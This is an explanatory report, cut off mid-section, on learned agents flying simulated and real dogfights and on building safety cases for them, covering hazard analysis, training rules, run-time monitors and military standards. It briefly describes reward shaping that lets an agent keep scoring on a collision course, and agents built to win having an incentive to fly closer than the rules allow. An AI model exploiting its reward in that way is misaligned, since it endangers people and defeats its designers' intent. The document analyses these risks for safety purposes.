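# Learned agents in close-range air combat and the safety case for flying them

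## Close-range air combat, learned agents and safety cases

Close-range air combat, or dogfighting, is combat between aircraft whose pilots can see each other. Air forces call it combat within visual range (WVR) and distinguish it from combat beyond visual range (BVR), where crews find their targets on radar and fire missiles at aircraft they may never see. In August 2020, a computer program beat an F-16 pilot in all five rounds at the end of the AlphaDogfight Trials, a simulated tournament. Since December 2022, programs of this kind have flown the X-62A, a modified F-16, in tests that later included mock dogfights against a crewed F-16. DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, sponsored both efforts. These mock dogfights were the first ever, according to its *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024).

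These programs are learned agents, meaning that they acquired their rule for choosing actions through training, whereas an ordinary autopilot follows rules that engineers wrote. The decision whether to let such software fly a real jet close to another one is of a kind often based on a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment.

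### How a dogfight works

The turning fight begins at the merge, when two approaching fighters pass each other. If neither pilot has an advantage at that moment, the position is neutral. Each then tries to get behind the other, because a fixed gun fires only where the nose points. Pilots judge who has the advantage by an imaginary line through the opponent's wingtips. A pilot behind that line is on the offensive, and the opponent is on the defensive.

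Much depends on how tightly and how quickly a jet can turn. In a level turn the wings produce lift equal to *n* times the aircraft's weight, where *n* is the load factor, the "g" that the pilot feels. Part of that lift holds the jet up. The rest, √(n² − 1) times the weight, pulls it sideways around a circle. Equating this sideways force with the force that circular motion at speed *V* requires gives the turn radius and the turn rate:

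radius r = V² / (g√(n² − 1))

rate ω = g√(n² − 1) / V

Here *g* is the acceleration of gravity, 32.2 ft/s², and the turn rate is in radians per second (1 radian is about 57.3 degrees). A jet flying at 700 ft/s, about 415 knots, and pulling 7 g turns at about 18 degrees a second on a radius of about 2,200 feet. It completes a circle in just under 20 seconds.

A jet turns fastest at its "corner" speed, the lowest speed at which the wings can produce the maximum load the airframe allows. At a given load factor, a slower jet turns in a smaller circle and changes direction faster, but available lift falls with the square of speed, so a slow jet cannot pull 7 g. The corner speed of the Navy's T-45 training jet is 410 knots, according to Naval Air Training Command's textbook for student fighter pilots, *Flight Training Instruction, Basic Fighter Maneuvering Section Engaged Maneuvering, T-45 Strike*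 (2016). A pilot who turns that hard loses about 8 knots every second. The T-45 can hold a turn without losing energy only in gentler turns, between 240 and 330 knots.

A pilot therefore uses up speed, but can also store it as height. An aircraft's energy per unit of weight is its height plus V²/2g. Slowing from 700 to 500 ft/s in a climb gains roughly 3,700 feet, ignoring thrust and drag, and a dive turns the height back into speed. Gravity also affects turns made while climbing or diving. A pilot who holds a steady 4 g through a loop gets only 3 g of turning at the bottom, where gravity opposes the pull, and 5 g at the top, where gravity helps.

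After the merge, the fight takes one of two basic forms, which The Aviationist's *Here Are The Basic Fighter Maneuvers Fundamentals You Need To Understand Dogfights* (2020) calls the pillars of dogfighting. Suppose the jets pass left side to left side. If both pilots turn left, each flies a separate circle and chases the other's tail. This is a two-circle or "rate" fight, and the jet that turns through more degrees per second usually wins. A jet turning at 18 degrees a second gains about 40 degrees on one turning at 16 in every 20-second circle. If one pilot turns left and the other right, they fly around roughly the same circle in opposite directions and meet again nose to nose. This is a one-circle or "radius" fight, and the jet with the smaller turn radius has the advantage. Navy Flight Manuals' *Flight Procedures* adds that the one-circle fight gains the most angle for each knot of speed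 lost and makes it easier to keep the opponent in sight.

The attacker aims to reach the control zone, the region behind an opponent from which the attacker can counter every defensive manoeuvre. For the T-45, Naval Air Training Command draws it as a cone from 2,000 to 4,000 feet behind the defender, 20 degrees wide at the near end and 40 at the far end. The attacker must also arrive with speed and angle under control, so getting behind an opponent quickly can require the opposite choices from staying there. An attacker who crosses the defender's path too close and at too steep an angle risks flying out in front, where the defender can become the attacker by reversing the turn at the right moment.

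The weapons engagement zone is the range and angle ahead of an aircraft in which its weapon can hit. Simulations define it very differently. In the AlphaDogfight Trials, a pilot or program won by pointing the nose at the opponent within 3,000 feet, according to the Royal Aeronautical Society's *Artificial Intelligence and air combat*. *Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives its simulated cannon a zone 3.5 km long (about 11,500 feet) and 8 degrees wide, and an aircraft inside it has an 80% chance of being destroyed at each time step. Navy instructors require more, either one second of accumulated tracking or two valid passing shots. The 2025 paper's cannon reaches almost four times as far as the AlphaDogfight gun, so agents trained in the two settings learn to fight differently and their win rates are not comparable.

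### Distance and time

Training rules add further constraints to mock combat. The Navy's rules set a minimum altitude, require pilots to stay at least 500 feet apart at all times and to break off gun attacks at 1,000 feet, and forbid gun attacks from the opponent's forward quarter. Any participant can stop the fight by calling "knock it off". The rules grew out of accidents and near-accidents, and student pilots must review them before every flight.

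They are hard to keep because the aircraft meet so quickly. Colonel James Valpiani, who then led the US Air Force Test Pilot School, told Defense News that the X-62A and its crewed opponent flew at up to 1,200 miles per hour and came within 2,000 feet of each other, with nose-to-nose passes. Two aircraft 2,000 feet apart and closing at 1,200 mph (1,760 ft/s) would meet in about 1.1 seconds. That is a plausible closing speed for two jets meeting head-on, though Valpiani did not say that his figure was the closing speed.

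The Navy textbook allows a third of a second of that time for a pilot to react, which leaves 0.8 seconds to turn. By the turn formula, a jet that reached 7 g instantly would move about 70 feet sideways in 0.8 seconds. To open a gap of 500 feet on its own, it would need to turn for a little over two seconds, so it would have to start when the aircraft were more than 4,000 feet apart. Real jets need more time because they have to roll and build up load. The two sides therefore have to arrange a safe pass at the merge well beforehand, because a pilot who first notices the problem at 2,000 feet cannot fix it by steering.

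### How an agent learns to fight

Most dogfighting agents come from reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error. DeMay, White and colleagues (2022) describe the general scheme in *AlphaDogfight Trials*, drawing on their work at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, which built the tournament's simulator. Many times a second, the agent receives an observation, a list of numbers describing the situation, and responds with an action, such as positions for the stick, rudder and throttle. The simulator then computes where both aircraft go next and returns a new observation and a reward, a number that is positive for good outcomes and negative for bad ones.

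The function that turns observations into actions is the policy. In current agents it is usually a neural network, a large formula with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers. Training changes those numbers so as to increase the total reward the policy can expect over a whole fight, commonly written as the average of

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and γ, a number slightly below 1, makes early rewards count a little more than late ones. Nobody tells the agent what a two-circle fight is. If turning that way leads to more reward, the adjustments make it more likely.

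Designers use the reward to tell the agent what they want, and it is easy to get wrong. A reward only for winning matches the goal but comes once per fight, which gives an untrained agent almost nothing to learn from. Designers therefore often add smaller rewards along the way, which is called reward shaping. DeMay and colleagues warn that this tends to encourage unintended behaviour. For example, an agent that earns points for keeping its nose on the opponent could keep earning them while on a head-on collision course. The agent also has no reason to respect a safety rule such as the 500-foot limit unless the reward or some outside constraint reflects it. Even then, a penalty for breaking the limit discourages breaches but does not prevent them.

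An agent also needs opponents, which often come from self-play, where it fights current and earlier versions of itself. In the laboratory's system, a new agent fought a stored collection of its predecessors and met the stronger ones more often. Once it won a set share of its fights, the system froze a copy, added it to the collection and began training the next version. The process needs no human pilots and runs much faster than real time, but the collection contains only the styles of fighting that training happened to produce.

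Two further design choices affect safety. The first is what the agent observes. In *Temporal Action Representation Learning for Tactical Resource Control and Subsequent Maneuver Generation* (2026), as is typical of simulation work, the agent receives its own attitude, height, velocity and acceleration, the range and relative angle to the opponent, and its remaining missiles and countermeasures. A simulator can supply these values exactly, but a real aircraft often cannot, partly because a nose radar covers only a cone ahead. According to The War Zone's *Next Big Challenge For AI Dogfighting Is Keeping Track Of Enemies*, onboard sensors also become much less useful at very close range, where human pilots rely on their eyes. A policy that performs very well with accurate data may therefore still act badly when data is late or missing.

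The other choice is how much of the flying to give to the learned agent. *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents* (2026), a study of simulated BVR combat, uses a learned policy to replace only the branch of a hand-written decision program that engages the enemy. Collision avoidance, reactions to threats and the return to base remain hand-written. A reviewer then has less learned behaviour to account for, but must still show that the hand-written parts take over in time.

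### What a safety case has to show

A safety case consists of a claim, an argument and evidence. For example, the claim might be that the agent will not bring its jet within 500 feet of the other aircraft during mock combat over a test range with a safety pilot aboard. The argument might be that the policy rarely commands such an approach, a separate monitor overrides it when it does, and the safety pilot can disconnect both. The evidence would include simulated fights, tests of the monitor and records from earlier flights.

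The evidence in a safety case needs an argument to connect it to the claim. Ten thousand clean simulated fights support the claim only if there is reason to think that the simulator reproduces the real jet's behaviour near the limit, and that the simulated opponents resemble the one the agent will meet. Similarly, as the time-scale example shows, if the case relies on the safety pilot to prevent a collision, it has to explain how the pilot would see the danger several thousand feet away. The stated use and environment matter just as much, because the case has to be reassessed if the software changes, the opponent is different or the cockpit is empty.

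Public discussion of these agents often conflates three questions: whether the agent fights well, whether it flies safely, and whether any use of force is lawful and under human control. The answers can differ greatly. Defense News reported that the simulated agents that won all five fights against human pilots had not yet been trained to follow safety guidelines, including the limits that keep a pilot from breaking the jet. Their victories were therefore good evidence of skill but not of safe flight. The X-62A tests provided evidence of safe flight but not of skill. Officials declined to give the score against the crewed F-16, and DARPA's programme manager, Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, said the purpose was to show that such agents could be tested safely.

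Skill and safety can also conflict. According to the Navy textbook, a pilot who keeps 500 feet away in a real head-on pass may fly into the opponent's weapons envelope. A rule that protects people in training may therefore lose the fight in war. An agent that has learned the training rules well is not necessarily fit for combat, and an agent built to win has some incentive to fly closer than the rules allow.

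Mock combat barely addresses the question of who decides to use force, and on what information, because nobody fires. That question is now a practical one. DefenseScoop's *Air Force touts successful CCA live-fire test with General Atomics* (2026) reports that a YFQ-42A, one of the uncrewed fighters in the US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) programme, fired an AIM-120 missile over the Mojave Desert, after a similar event with the manufacturer Anduril in July. Such a launch provides evidence about the aircraft and its weapon, but the decision to fire needs a different kind of evidence.

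### Why researchers chose the dogfight

DARPA's *Training AI to Win a Dogfight* (2019), the announcement of its Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme, said that dogfights "should be rare in the future" but gave two reasons for choosing them. A dogfight has a clear objective, a measurable outcome and firm physical limits, which makes it a good test for automation. Air forces also teach their pilots to dogfight early, because it shows instructors and colleagues whom they can trust. DARPA hoped that pilots who had seen software handle a dogfight would let it do the split-second manoeuvring and concentrate on directing the wider battle.

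The military had previously used automation for predictable tasks, such as pulling a jet up before it hits the ground. Dogfighting appeals as a test for learned agents partly because it is dangerous. Valpiani called it "inherently very dangerous" and among the hardest skills a military pilot must master. The reasoning is that if an agent can keep to the rules in a dogfight, people have grounds to trust it elsewhere. DARPA's *ACE* accordingly lists measuring, calibrating and increasing human trust among the programme's tasks. Calibration matters most to a safety case, since a pilot who trusts an agent more than its record warrants is a hazard.

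The features that make the dogfight a convenient test also limit what success in it can prove. Tim Grayson, a DARPA office director, called it "a closed-world problem that an AI algorithm can learn really well" in Aviation Week's *DARPA: AI's Dogfighting Win Shows Potential For Teaming With Humans*. War is not a closed world, and the Royal Aeronautical Society listed what the AlphaDogfight matches left out: missiles, radar and other sensors, defensive aids, wingmen, other threats, fuel worries and rules of engagement. JAPCC, a NATO-accredited centre for the study of air power, asked in *Artificial Intelligence* how the winning program would have fared beyond visual range, where deception and electronic warfare play a large part. Success in the dogfight seems a good reason to trust an agent to control an aircraft at its limits, but it offers much less support for trusting the agent's judgement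 when the picture of the battle is uncertain.

### Whether dogfighting still matters

The case against the dogfight rests mainly on records of how aircraft have shot each other down. *Trends in Air-to-Air Combat* (Stillion, 2015) compiles 1,467 confirmed victories over fixed-wing aircraft between 1965 and 2013. Pilots scored more than 200 gun kills in the 1970s and 26 in the 1980s. Of the 59 victories after 1990, two came from guns and most came from missiles fired beyond visual range. Air forces tend to overcount their victories, sometimes by a factor of two or more, but Stillion argues that the shift from guns to missiles should hold despite this error.

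The decline of the gun does not by itself show that close combat declined as much. In the 1991 Gulf War, coalition crews scored their air-to-air missile kills in 33 engagements with Iraqi fixed-wing aircraft, and Stillion counts 16 of these, just under half, as beyond visual range. Turning fights had become rare, though, and only four or five engagements involved much manoeuvring (the count given is four, but the percentages imply five). The numbers since 1990 are small, and the Gulf War figures come from a lopsided contest in which airborne radar aircraft found and identified the target before the fighters did in 27 of the 33 engagements.

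Defenders of dogfight training doubt that the next war will stay at long range. The Navy textbook says pilots have fought and won most air battles within sight of each other, which is fair for the whole history of air combat, if not for recent years. It says jamming, rules of engagement, mistakes with cockpit switches or a moment's inattention can turn a long-range fight into a close one. Retired General Michael Moseley, a former Air Force chief of staff, recalled in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Dogfighting’s Premature Demise* that the service had made the same case against dogfighting in the 1950s, built fighters without guns and suffered for it over Vietnam. Stillion's own account supports part of this. American crews in Vietnam carried long-range missiles but scored only two confirmed kills beyond visual range, largely because they had to close in to tell friend from enemy.

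The disagreement is therefore about whether crews can reliably identify other aircraft at long range while a capable enemy jams their radars and threatens their support aircraft. If they can, close fights should stay rare; otherwise, some will happen whether or not anyone wants them. Stillion also argues that two competent opponents who meet at close range would probably destroy each other, because a modern short-range missile, aimed with the pilot's helmet, can hit an aircraft behind the one that fires it. The agents have shown that they can out-turn an enemy and reach the control zone, but that ability would then be worth much less even in the close fights that do occur.

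This does not undermine DARPA's reason for using the dogfight as a test, which never depended on how often dogfights happen, but it does mean that the results have to transfer to a different kind of fight. *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026) reported in November 2026 that CCA drones running Shield AI's Hivemind software had flown BVR tactics in formation for the first time. DARPA's next programme is also moving to long-range combat between groups of aircraft, using standard F-16s that a pilot can switch between human and AI control. When DARPA (2026) announced the first of those flights in July, Valpiani, by then a brigadier general managing the programme, said that "many hard questions remain" about how well AI will perform in such combat and how far people can trust it.

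## Listing the hazards and the claims the case must prove

Analysts must define the system and where it will fly before they can list an agent's hazards. For a dogfighting agent, the system boundary must include much more than the neural network, which only issues commands. The jet's safety also depends on the sensors and data links that report the other aircraft's position, the flight controls that carry out the commands, the monitor that can override those commands (run-time assurance), the safety pilot and the people who control the range.

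Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022) show how to draw that boundary in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control*. With support from the Air Force Research Laboratory, where Hobbs and Heiner worked, they analysed a hypothetical flight test called Have Leash. In the test, a network trained by reinforcement learning would steer a jet, either the X-62A or a specially equipped Learjet, into formation with a crewed lead aircraft. Their diagram of the jet contains the network, the crew, the data recorder, two monitors and the switch that selects whose commands reach the controls. One monitor prevents collisions and keeps the jet inside the range. The other hands control to the safety pilot if the jet exceeds limits such as those on airspeed or load factor. The analysis also includes the lead aircraft, the ground station and other traffic, but covers only the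 time between switching the network on and switching it off.

The operating conditions limit the two aircraft to daytime flight in clear weather, between fixed minimum and maximum altitudes, with no adversaries and no nearby traffic except perhaps a photo aircraft. The lead flies a planned manoeuvre and deviates from it only within set bounds.

Most of these conditions could carry over to a mock dogfight, but the cooperative lead could not, because an opponent tries to be hard to predict. The analyst instead has to specify which aircraft the opponent flies, whether it has simulated missiles as well as a gun, and whether its pilot will keep to the training rules. Hobbs and colleagues also assume that a pilot or someone on the ground will notice if conditions drift outside those foreseen. That assumption would need its own evidence in a dogfight, because the pilots are busy and the situation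 changes within seconds.

### From losses to hazards

Hobbs and colleagues used Systems Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which comes from the work of the safety engineer Nancy Leveson. STPA treats accidents as failures of control, so it covers design errors, poor human decisions and parts that work as designed but interact badly, as well as the broken parts that older methods mainly focus on. This suits a learned agent, which can fly into another aircraft even when no part has broken.

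The first step is to list the unacceptable losses. Hobbs and colleagues name five: death or injury, damage to property on the ground, damage to the aircraft, the consequences of entering prohibited airspace, and mission failure.

The second step is to list the hazards, the conditions that can lead to those losses. *MIL-STD-882E*, the US Defense Department's 2012 system-safety standard, likewise defines a hazard as a condition and a mishap as an event. A mid-air collision, for example, is a mishap, and the hazard is flying closer than the minimum separation. The distinction is useful because engineers can measure and control the distance between aircraft before anyone is hurt.

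Have Leash lists six hazards: too little separation from other aircraft or terrain, loss of control, leaving the permitted airspace, manoeuvres violent enough to harm the pilot or the jet, loss of recorded data, and failure to carry out the planned test. Lost data counts as a hazard because the crew must fly the test again and take the same risks twice. Each hazard gives a safety constraint that rules it out. For loss of control, the constraint is "the aircraft shall maintain control".

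The formation test involved no weapons and no enemy. A list for a dogfighting agent needs to add unintended weapon release and misidentification, and might start like this:

| Hazard | How a learned agent could cause it | Starting point for a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Too close to another aircraft | It holds a head-on course to get a gun shot | Minimum separation of 500 feet |
| Too close to the ground | It dives for speed and pulls out late | Floor of 5,000 feet above the ground |
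| Leaving the range | It chases an opponent across the boundary | Boundary, less the room needed to turn |
| Loss of control or overstress | It repeats a turn that the simulator allowed but the real airframe does not | Limits on load factor, airspeed and angle of attack |
| Harm to the pilot aboard | It applies high g suddenly or too often | Limits on what the pilot's body can take |
| Unintended weapon release | Its simulated "fire" command reaches a live weapon | No live weapon aboard |
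| Misidentification | It takes the photo aircraft for the opponent | Confirmed track on every aircraft, or the fight stops |

These hazards can affect one another. Hobbs and colleagues point out that a controller can stay within every limit and still physically wear down the pilot, who is the last safeguard against all the other hazards. Taking the pilot out of the cockpit removes the risk of wearing them down, but it also removes that safeguard.

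A single fault can also set off several hazards. The study lists 14 such common causes, among them loss of GPS, loss of communications, a distracted pilot and a hostile takeover of the aircraft. In the Have Leash design, the network, both monitors and the pilot receive the same position reports. A false position could therefore undermine every layer of protection except what the pilot can see out of the window.

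### Training rules as measurable limits

Many of the numbers come from the training rules. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Operations Rules and Procedures* (AFMAN 11-214, 2022) sets a minimum separation of 500 feet by day, the same as the Navy's rules, and 1,000 feet at night or in bad weather. Pilots may manoeuvre without restriction only above 5,000 feet, with five nautical miles of visibility and a visible horizon. Below that height they may not roll or make exaggerated vertical manoeuvres, and the steepest permitted dive is 40 degrees at 4,000 feet and 30 degrees at 3,000.

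The 5,000-foot floor gives the safety pilot some time to react. A jet flying straight down at 700 ft/s needs about 2,350 feet to level out with a steady 7 g pull, if its speed stays constant. A pilot who passes 5,000 feet in such a dive therefore has almost four seconds to start pulling up. This makes the safety pilot a believable defence against hitting the ground, but a poor one against a head-on collision, which may allow only a second or so.

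For head-on passes, the manual requires an attacker who is roughly in front of the opponent, more than 135 degrees off its tail, to break off any gun attack inside 9,000 feet. At a closing speed of 1,200 mph, that leaves about five seconds to arrange a safe pass. Each pilot keeps to the right unless that would make the flight paths cross, and the one whose nose is higher tries to go above.

An agent's earlier training may have taught it to break this rule. The simulated gun in the AlphaDogfight Trials reached 3,000 feet, so any shot from the front quarter there would have broken it. A developer who starts from an agent that took such shots has to show in the safety case that later training removed the habit or that something else blocks it.

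Some rules are much harder to turn into numbers. An attacker who loses sight of the defender must turn away from the defender's last known position, and a defender who loses sight of the attacker must fly predictably. An agent that gets the opponent's position over a data link does not lose sight of the opponent the way a pilot does. Someone has to restate the rule for the agent, perhaps as a maximum age for the last position report, and then justify the figure. When anyone calls "knock it off", all aircraft must acknowledge the call, stop manoeuvring and separate. The case also has to state whether the agent does this itself or the safety pilot switches the agent off first.

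The manual controls unintended weapon release largely by removing the weapon. Aircraft do not carry live air-to-air missiles in peacetime except for listed purposes such as air-defence alert and weapons tests. With few exceptions, pilots simulating gun attacks must fly without ammunition or make the gun safe. An inspection of the aircraft can therefore provide the evidence on this hazard in a safety case for unarmed mock combat. A case for armed flight needs other evidence and must also satisfy DoD Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons.

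Under the rules for remotely piloted aircraft, crewed aircraft must stay 1,000 feet away from them even with both radio and visual contact, and in air-to-air training the remotely piloted aircraft must remain in its assigned block of altitude. If the Air Force applied these rules to an uncrewed dogfighter, they would prohibit a free turning fight at 500 feet. Evidence from tests with a safety pilot aboard would not be enough to determine what rules should replace them.

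### One hazard followed to a requirement

After listing the hazards, analysts using STPA draw the control structure, a diagram of who commands what and what information comes back. They then ask how each signal could be unsafe. It may occur when it shouldn't, be missing when it is needed, come too early or too late, or last for the wrong length of time. For each unsafe case, they work out what could cause it and write a requirement to prevent it.

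An unsafe signal from the collision monitor to the control switch can lead to the hazard of too little separation between the jets. The monitor normally passes on the network's command unchanged, but if that command would bring the jets too close, it sends the nearest safe one instead. The signal is unsafe if it arrives late, which can happen if the monitor's calculation takes longer than its time slot, or frame. Hobbs and colleagues therefore require the monitor to find its answer within a portion of the frame.

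Nobody can test the requirement until its figures are set. Suppose the monitor runs 50 times a second, so each frame lasts 20 milliseconds. The requirement might then be that the monitor, running on the flight computer, always delivers its command within 10 milliseconds. At a closing speed of 1,760 ft/s, the aircraft approach each other by about 35 feet per frame, so ten late frames in a row would use up about 350 of the 500 feet. Engineers could replay thousands of difficult encounters on the real computer and record the longest response time. They would also need to analyse the program's timing, since the longest response time in a test may not be the longest possible.

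The requirement also needs a fallback. In Have Leash, if the monitor sends nothing, the switch alerts the safety pilot and gives the pilot control. That is reasonable in formation flight, because the wingman is meant to close at less than 10 ft/s once it is within 300 feet of the lead, so even at 100 feet the pilot has at least ten seconds to react. At a head-on merge, the pilot has almost no time. A dogfighting agent would need a fallback that works without the pilot, such as an escape manoeuvre that the monitor prepared in the previous frame.

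The analysis found several problems that a search for broken parts could easily miss. An engineer might switch the monitor back on when the jet was already too close to the lead. One component might send a speed in feet per second to another that expected knots. The crew might enter a new range boundary in flight when the jet had no room left to turn. The analysis also led the team to add several feedback signals that their diagram had lacked.

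STPA does not estimate how likely a scenario is, and it covers only the scenarios that the analysts think of. Hobbs and colleagues describe their requirements as early work, and some of the requirements use words such as "reasonable" that no test can check. Their analysis also leaves some risks to the network's training and the safety pilot. For example, the designers would penalise the network in training for lingering in the lead's jet wash, but the monitor would not prevent it, so the safety pilot has to know that the monitor does not cover this hazard.

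### What the military standards require

STPA does not determine how much risk is acceptable. *MIL-STD-882E* provides a scale that combines severity with probability. A mishap is catastrophic if it could kill someone or cost $10 million or more, which covers any mid-air collision between fighters. A catastrophic mishap is a high risk if it is likely to happen at some time in an aircraft's life, a serious risk if it is unlikely but possible, and a medium risk if it is "improbable", which generally means less than one in a million. Only eliminating the hazard brings the risk below medium. Each programme must document what its probability figures mean, and one in a million fights is a very different standard from one in a million flight hours.

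The standard also ranks the remedies from best to worst: eliminating the hazard, changing the design to reduce the risk, adding engineered safety features, adding warnings, and relying on procedures and training. For catastrophic hazards, a programme should avoid relying on procedures and training alone. By this ranking, the "knock it off" call and a well-briefed safety pilot are among the weakest protections, and a monitor is stronger. The strongest protection against collision is to fly without a second aircraft, which Hobbs and colleagues plan to do at first by using a simulated lead whose position the real jet receives by data link.

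A designated authority must formally accept a known risk before anyone is exposed to it, and a representative of the users must agree if the risk is serious or high. The U.S. Air Force's *DAFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AEDCSUP* (2026), a safety supplement that took effect in May, still refers to the standard's risk categories.

Programmes assess software separately because failure rates for parts that wear out do not describe it well. They classify each software function by how much control it has and how severe the possible mishap is, and the combination determines how thoroughly they must analyse and test the software. A dogfighting agent would rank near the top on both counts, especially where nothing else could intervene before a collision.

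MIL-HDBK-516C, the US military's handbook of airworthiness criteria, covers the safety of the whole aircraft. It lists criteria for structures, flight controls, engines, software and other areas, and ways to show compliance. Each programme picks the criteria that apply. An agent that can command any manoeuvre affects several of these areas, since it may load the airframe differently from a human pilot.

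Britain puts more weight on the argument itself. Its Military Aviation Authority requires a safety case for each air system, kept up to date for as long as the system flies. A named senior officer, the duty holder, answers for the risk to life and must show that it is tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable. JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence's 2024 directive on dependable AI, adds requirements for AI throughout its life, including clear responsibility and evidence that it performs reliably in its intended use. A British team would need to meet both sets of requirements, because good evidence about the AI does not show that the aircraft is safe.

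### Why checking the code is not enough

Conventional software assurance follows a chain. Engineers write requirements, trace each one to the lines of code that implement it, and run tests that exercise every line. A neural network breaks the chain in the middle. A small policy with one hidden layer could consist of a single formula:

action = W₂ · max(0, W₁ · observation + b₁) + b₂

W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂ are tables of numbers set by training. A programmer can check in an afternoon that the code computes this formula correctly. That does not show whether the jet will keep 500 feet away, because a safe policy and a dangerous one can share the same code and differ only in the numbers. No single number corresponds to the separation rule, so a reviewer cannot trace the rule to the part that implements it. Testing every line of code does not help either, because a handful of observations will usually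 run all of it.

Civil aviation has the same difficulty. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues, 2023) reported that engineers had no broadly accepted way to determine how often a machine-learning component will fail or to show that it is good enough. It concluded that a learned component working alone is unlikely to be acceptable where safety requirements are moderate or higher.

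One alternative is to put a simple monitor beside the learned component. The monitor must meet the most demanding assurance level, A on a scale from A to E, while the learned component meets a lower one such as C. This moves the hardest proof to software that engineers can check by ordinary means. But the arrangement assumes that losing the learned function matters less than letting it do something wrong. In a dogfight that is only partly true, because a jet in a hard turn close to another aircraft still needs something to fly it after the monitor cuts the agent off.

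Regulators have not yet agreed on a replacement for the old chain. SAE and EUROCAE, industry bodies that write many civil aviation standards, have been drafting a joint process standard for machine learning. In 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published guidance that covered supervised and unsupervised learning, in which a model learns from a fixed dataset, and left reinforcement learning for later. In November 2025, it proposed its first detailed specifications for trustworthy AI.

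In the United States, Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, reported in July that existing certification standards may not be adequate for such systems. They tried another approach on a hypothetical system that uses cameras to line an aircraft up with the runway after touchdown. It asks the applicant to establish three properties:

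- Intent: the written requirements capture what people actually want.
- Correctness: the system meets those requirements in the conditions it will foreseeably encounter.
- Innocuity: anything else the system does is harmless.

The US Federal Aviation Administration and NASA are considering these properties as a basis for approving software that current standards do not fit. Innocuity seems particularly relevant to a dogfighting agent, since training may produce tactics that nobody asked for. The report is not official policy, and its arguments cover only supervised learning, where people can inspect the examples a network learned from, whereas a dogfighting agent generates its own examples as it fights.

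### Writing the argument down

Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which came from the University of York in the 1990s, is a way to draw a safety case as a diagram. Rectangles contain claims, called goals. Parallelograms give the strategy for breaking a goal into smaller ones, and circles contain evidence, such as a test report. Other shapes record context, assumptions and justifications, and a small diamond marks a goal that still lacks support. Drawing a weak argument doesn't make it stronger, but it helps a reviewer find the gap sooner.

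York researchers later produced AMLAS, a six-stage method for building the part of the safety case that covers a machine-learning component. Developers define the component's role, derive its safety requirements from those of the whole system, justify the training data, justify how they trained the model, verify the model, and show that it still works once installed. Each stage produces a piece of the GSN argument.

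The data stage fits reinforcement learning poorly because a dogfighting agent has no fixed data set. What it learns depends on the simulator, the reward and the opponents, so a team would have to justify those instead. The opponents are probably the hardest to justify because each new version of the agent changes them. York researchers published an adaptation, AMLAS-RL, in 2025. Their running example is a wheeled vehicle that has to reach a target without hitting anything, which is much easier than facing an opponent that fights back.

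### A top-level argument for a dogfighting agent

The top claim for a first series of flights might be that this version of the agent and its monitor can fly one-against-one mock gun combat, by day, above 5,000 feet, over a named range and with a safety pilot aboard, at a risk that the responsible authority has accepted. It could rest on seven smaller claims:

1. The hazard list covers the ways in which the system could cause a loss. The evidence is the STPA, accident records and review by pilots.
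2. The jet is safe if it keeps to the stated limits. The evidence is the training rules and calculations of turning and stopping distances.
3. The policy rarely commands a breach of those limits, even against opponents it did not meet in training. The evidence is simulated fights, including fights against opponents built to provoke a breach. **This is the hardest claim to support.**
4. The monitor prevents the breaches that the policy does command. The evidence is mathematical proof, timing tests and flight tests.
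5. The crew can recover from any remaining failure that leaves them time to act. The evidence is trials with pilots in a simulator.
6. No live weapon is aboard. The evidence is an inspection before each flight.
7. The software, aircraft and conditions match those that produced the evidence. The evidence is configuration records and comparisons of simulated with real flights.

The third claim is the hardest to prove because nobody can list all the ways an opponent might fly. A million simulated fights against 50 opponents give a good estimate of how the agent behaves against those 50, but much less information about how it would behave against a different opponent, and a human pilot may deliberately try something new.

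A team could depend less on this claim by relying on the monitor, and it probably should. Suppose the policy commands a breach in one fight in 1,000 and the monitor misses one such command in 1,000. Multiplying the two gives one breach in a million fights, but only if the failures are independent, and they may well not be. The Have Leash monitor protects a jet from a lead that flies a planned manoeuvre, whereas a dogfighting monitor has to assume something about what the opponent will do next. An opponent who does something the designers did not foresee could cause the policy to give a bad command and the monitor to miss it.

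## Training an agent to dogfight, and results in simulation

How often a policy commands something dangerous depends largely on what its developers rewarded in training and which opponents they chose. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2023) describes PHANG-MAN, the Lockheed Martin agent that came second of eight in the trials. The paper gives the agent's reward formulas, training opponents and training schedule, and the faults its engineers noticed afterwards. Several of PHANG-MAN's design choices were sensible ways to win a simulated gunfight but would be dangerous in a real jet.

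### The simulated jet and its gun

PHANG-MAN flew an F-16 modelled in JSBSim, an open-source program that calculates how an aircraft moves and rotates. The agent set the aileron, elevator, rudder and throttle inputs to the jet's flight control system 50 times per simulated second. It received the opponent's exact distance, direction, orientation and velocity, because the simulator added no sensor noise.

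The simulated gun fired no bullets. An agent damaged its opponent whenever the opponent was between 500 and 3,000 feet away and within about one degree of where the agent's nose pointed. If full health is 1, the damage per second at a distance of *d* feet was

(3000 − d) / 2500

At a range of 1,000 feet, the damage rate was 0.8 per second, so a kill took 1.25 seconds. At 2,500 feet, the rate was 0.2 per second and a kill took 5 seconds. A jet also lost if it went below an altitude of 1,000 feet, and a fight without a winner after 300 seconds was a draw.

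The rule favours flying very close. Suppose two jets fly straight at each other at 700 ft/s each, closing at 1,400 ft/s. An agent with perfect aim takes 1.8 seconds to go from 3,000 to 500 feet and does 0.89 of the damage needed for a kill. If it turns away at 1,000 feet, it does only 0.57. The stretch from 1,000 to 500 feet takes up 20% of the time but provides 36% of the damage. The Navy's training rules would forbid the whole attack.

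### Three policies and a selector

PHANG-MAN consists of four neural networks. Three of them are complete dogfighting policies with different styles:

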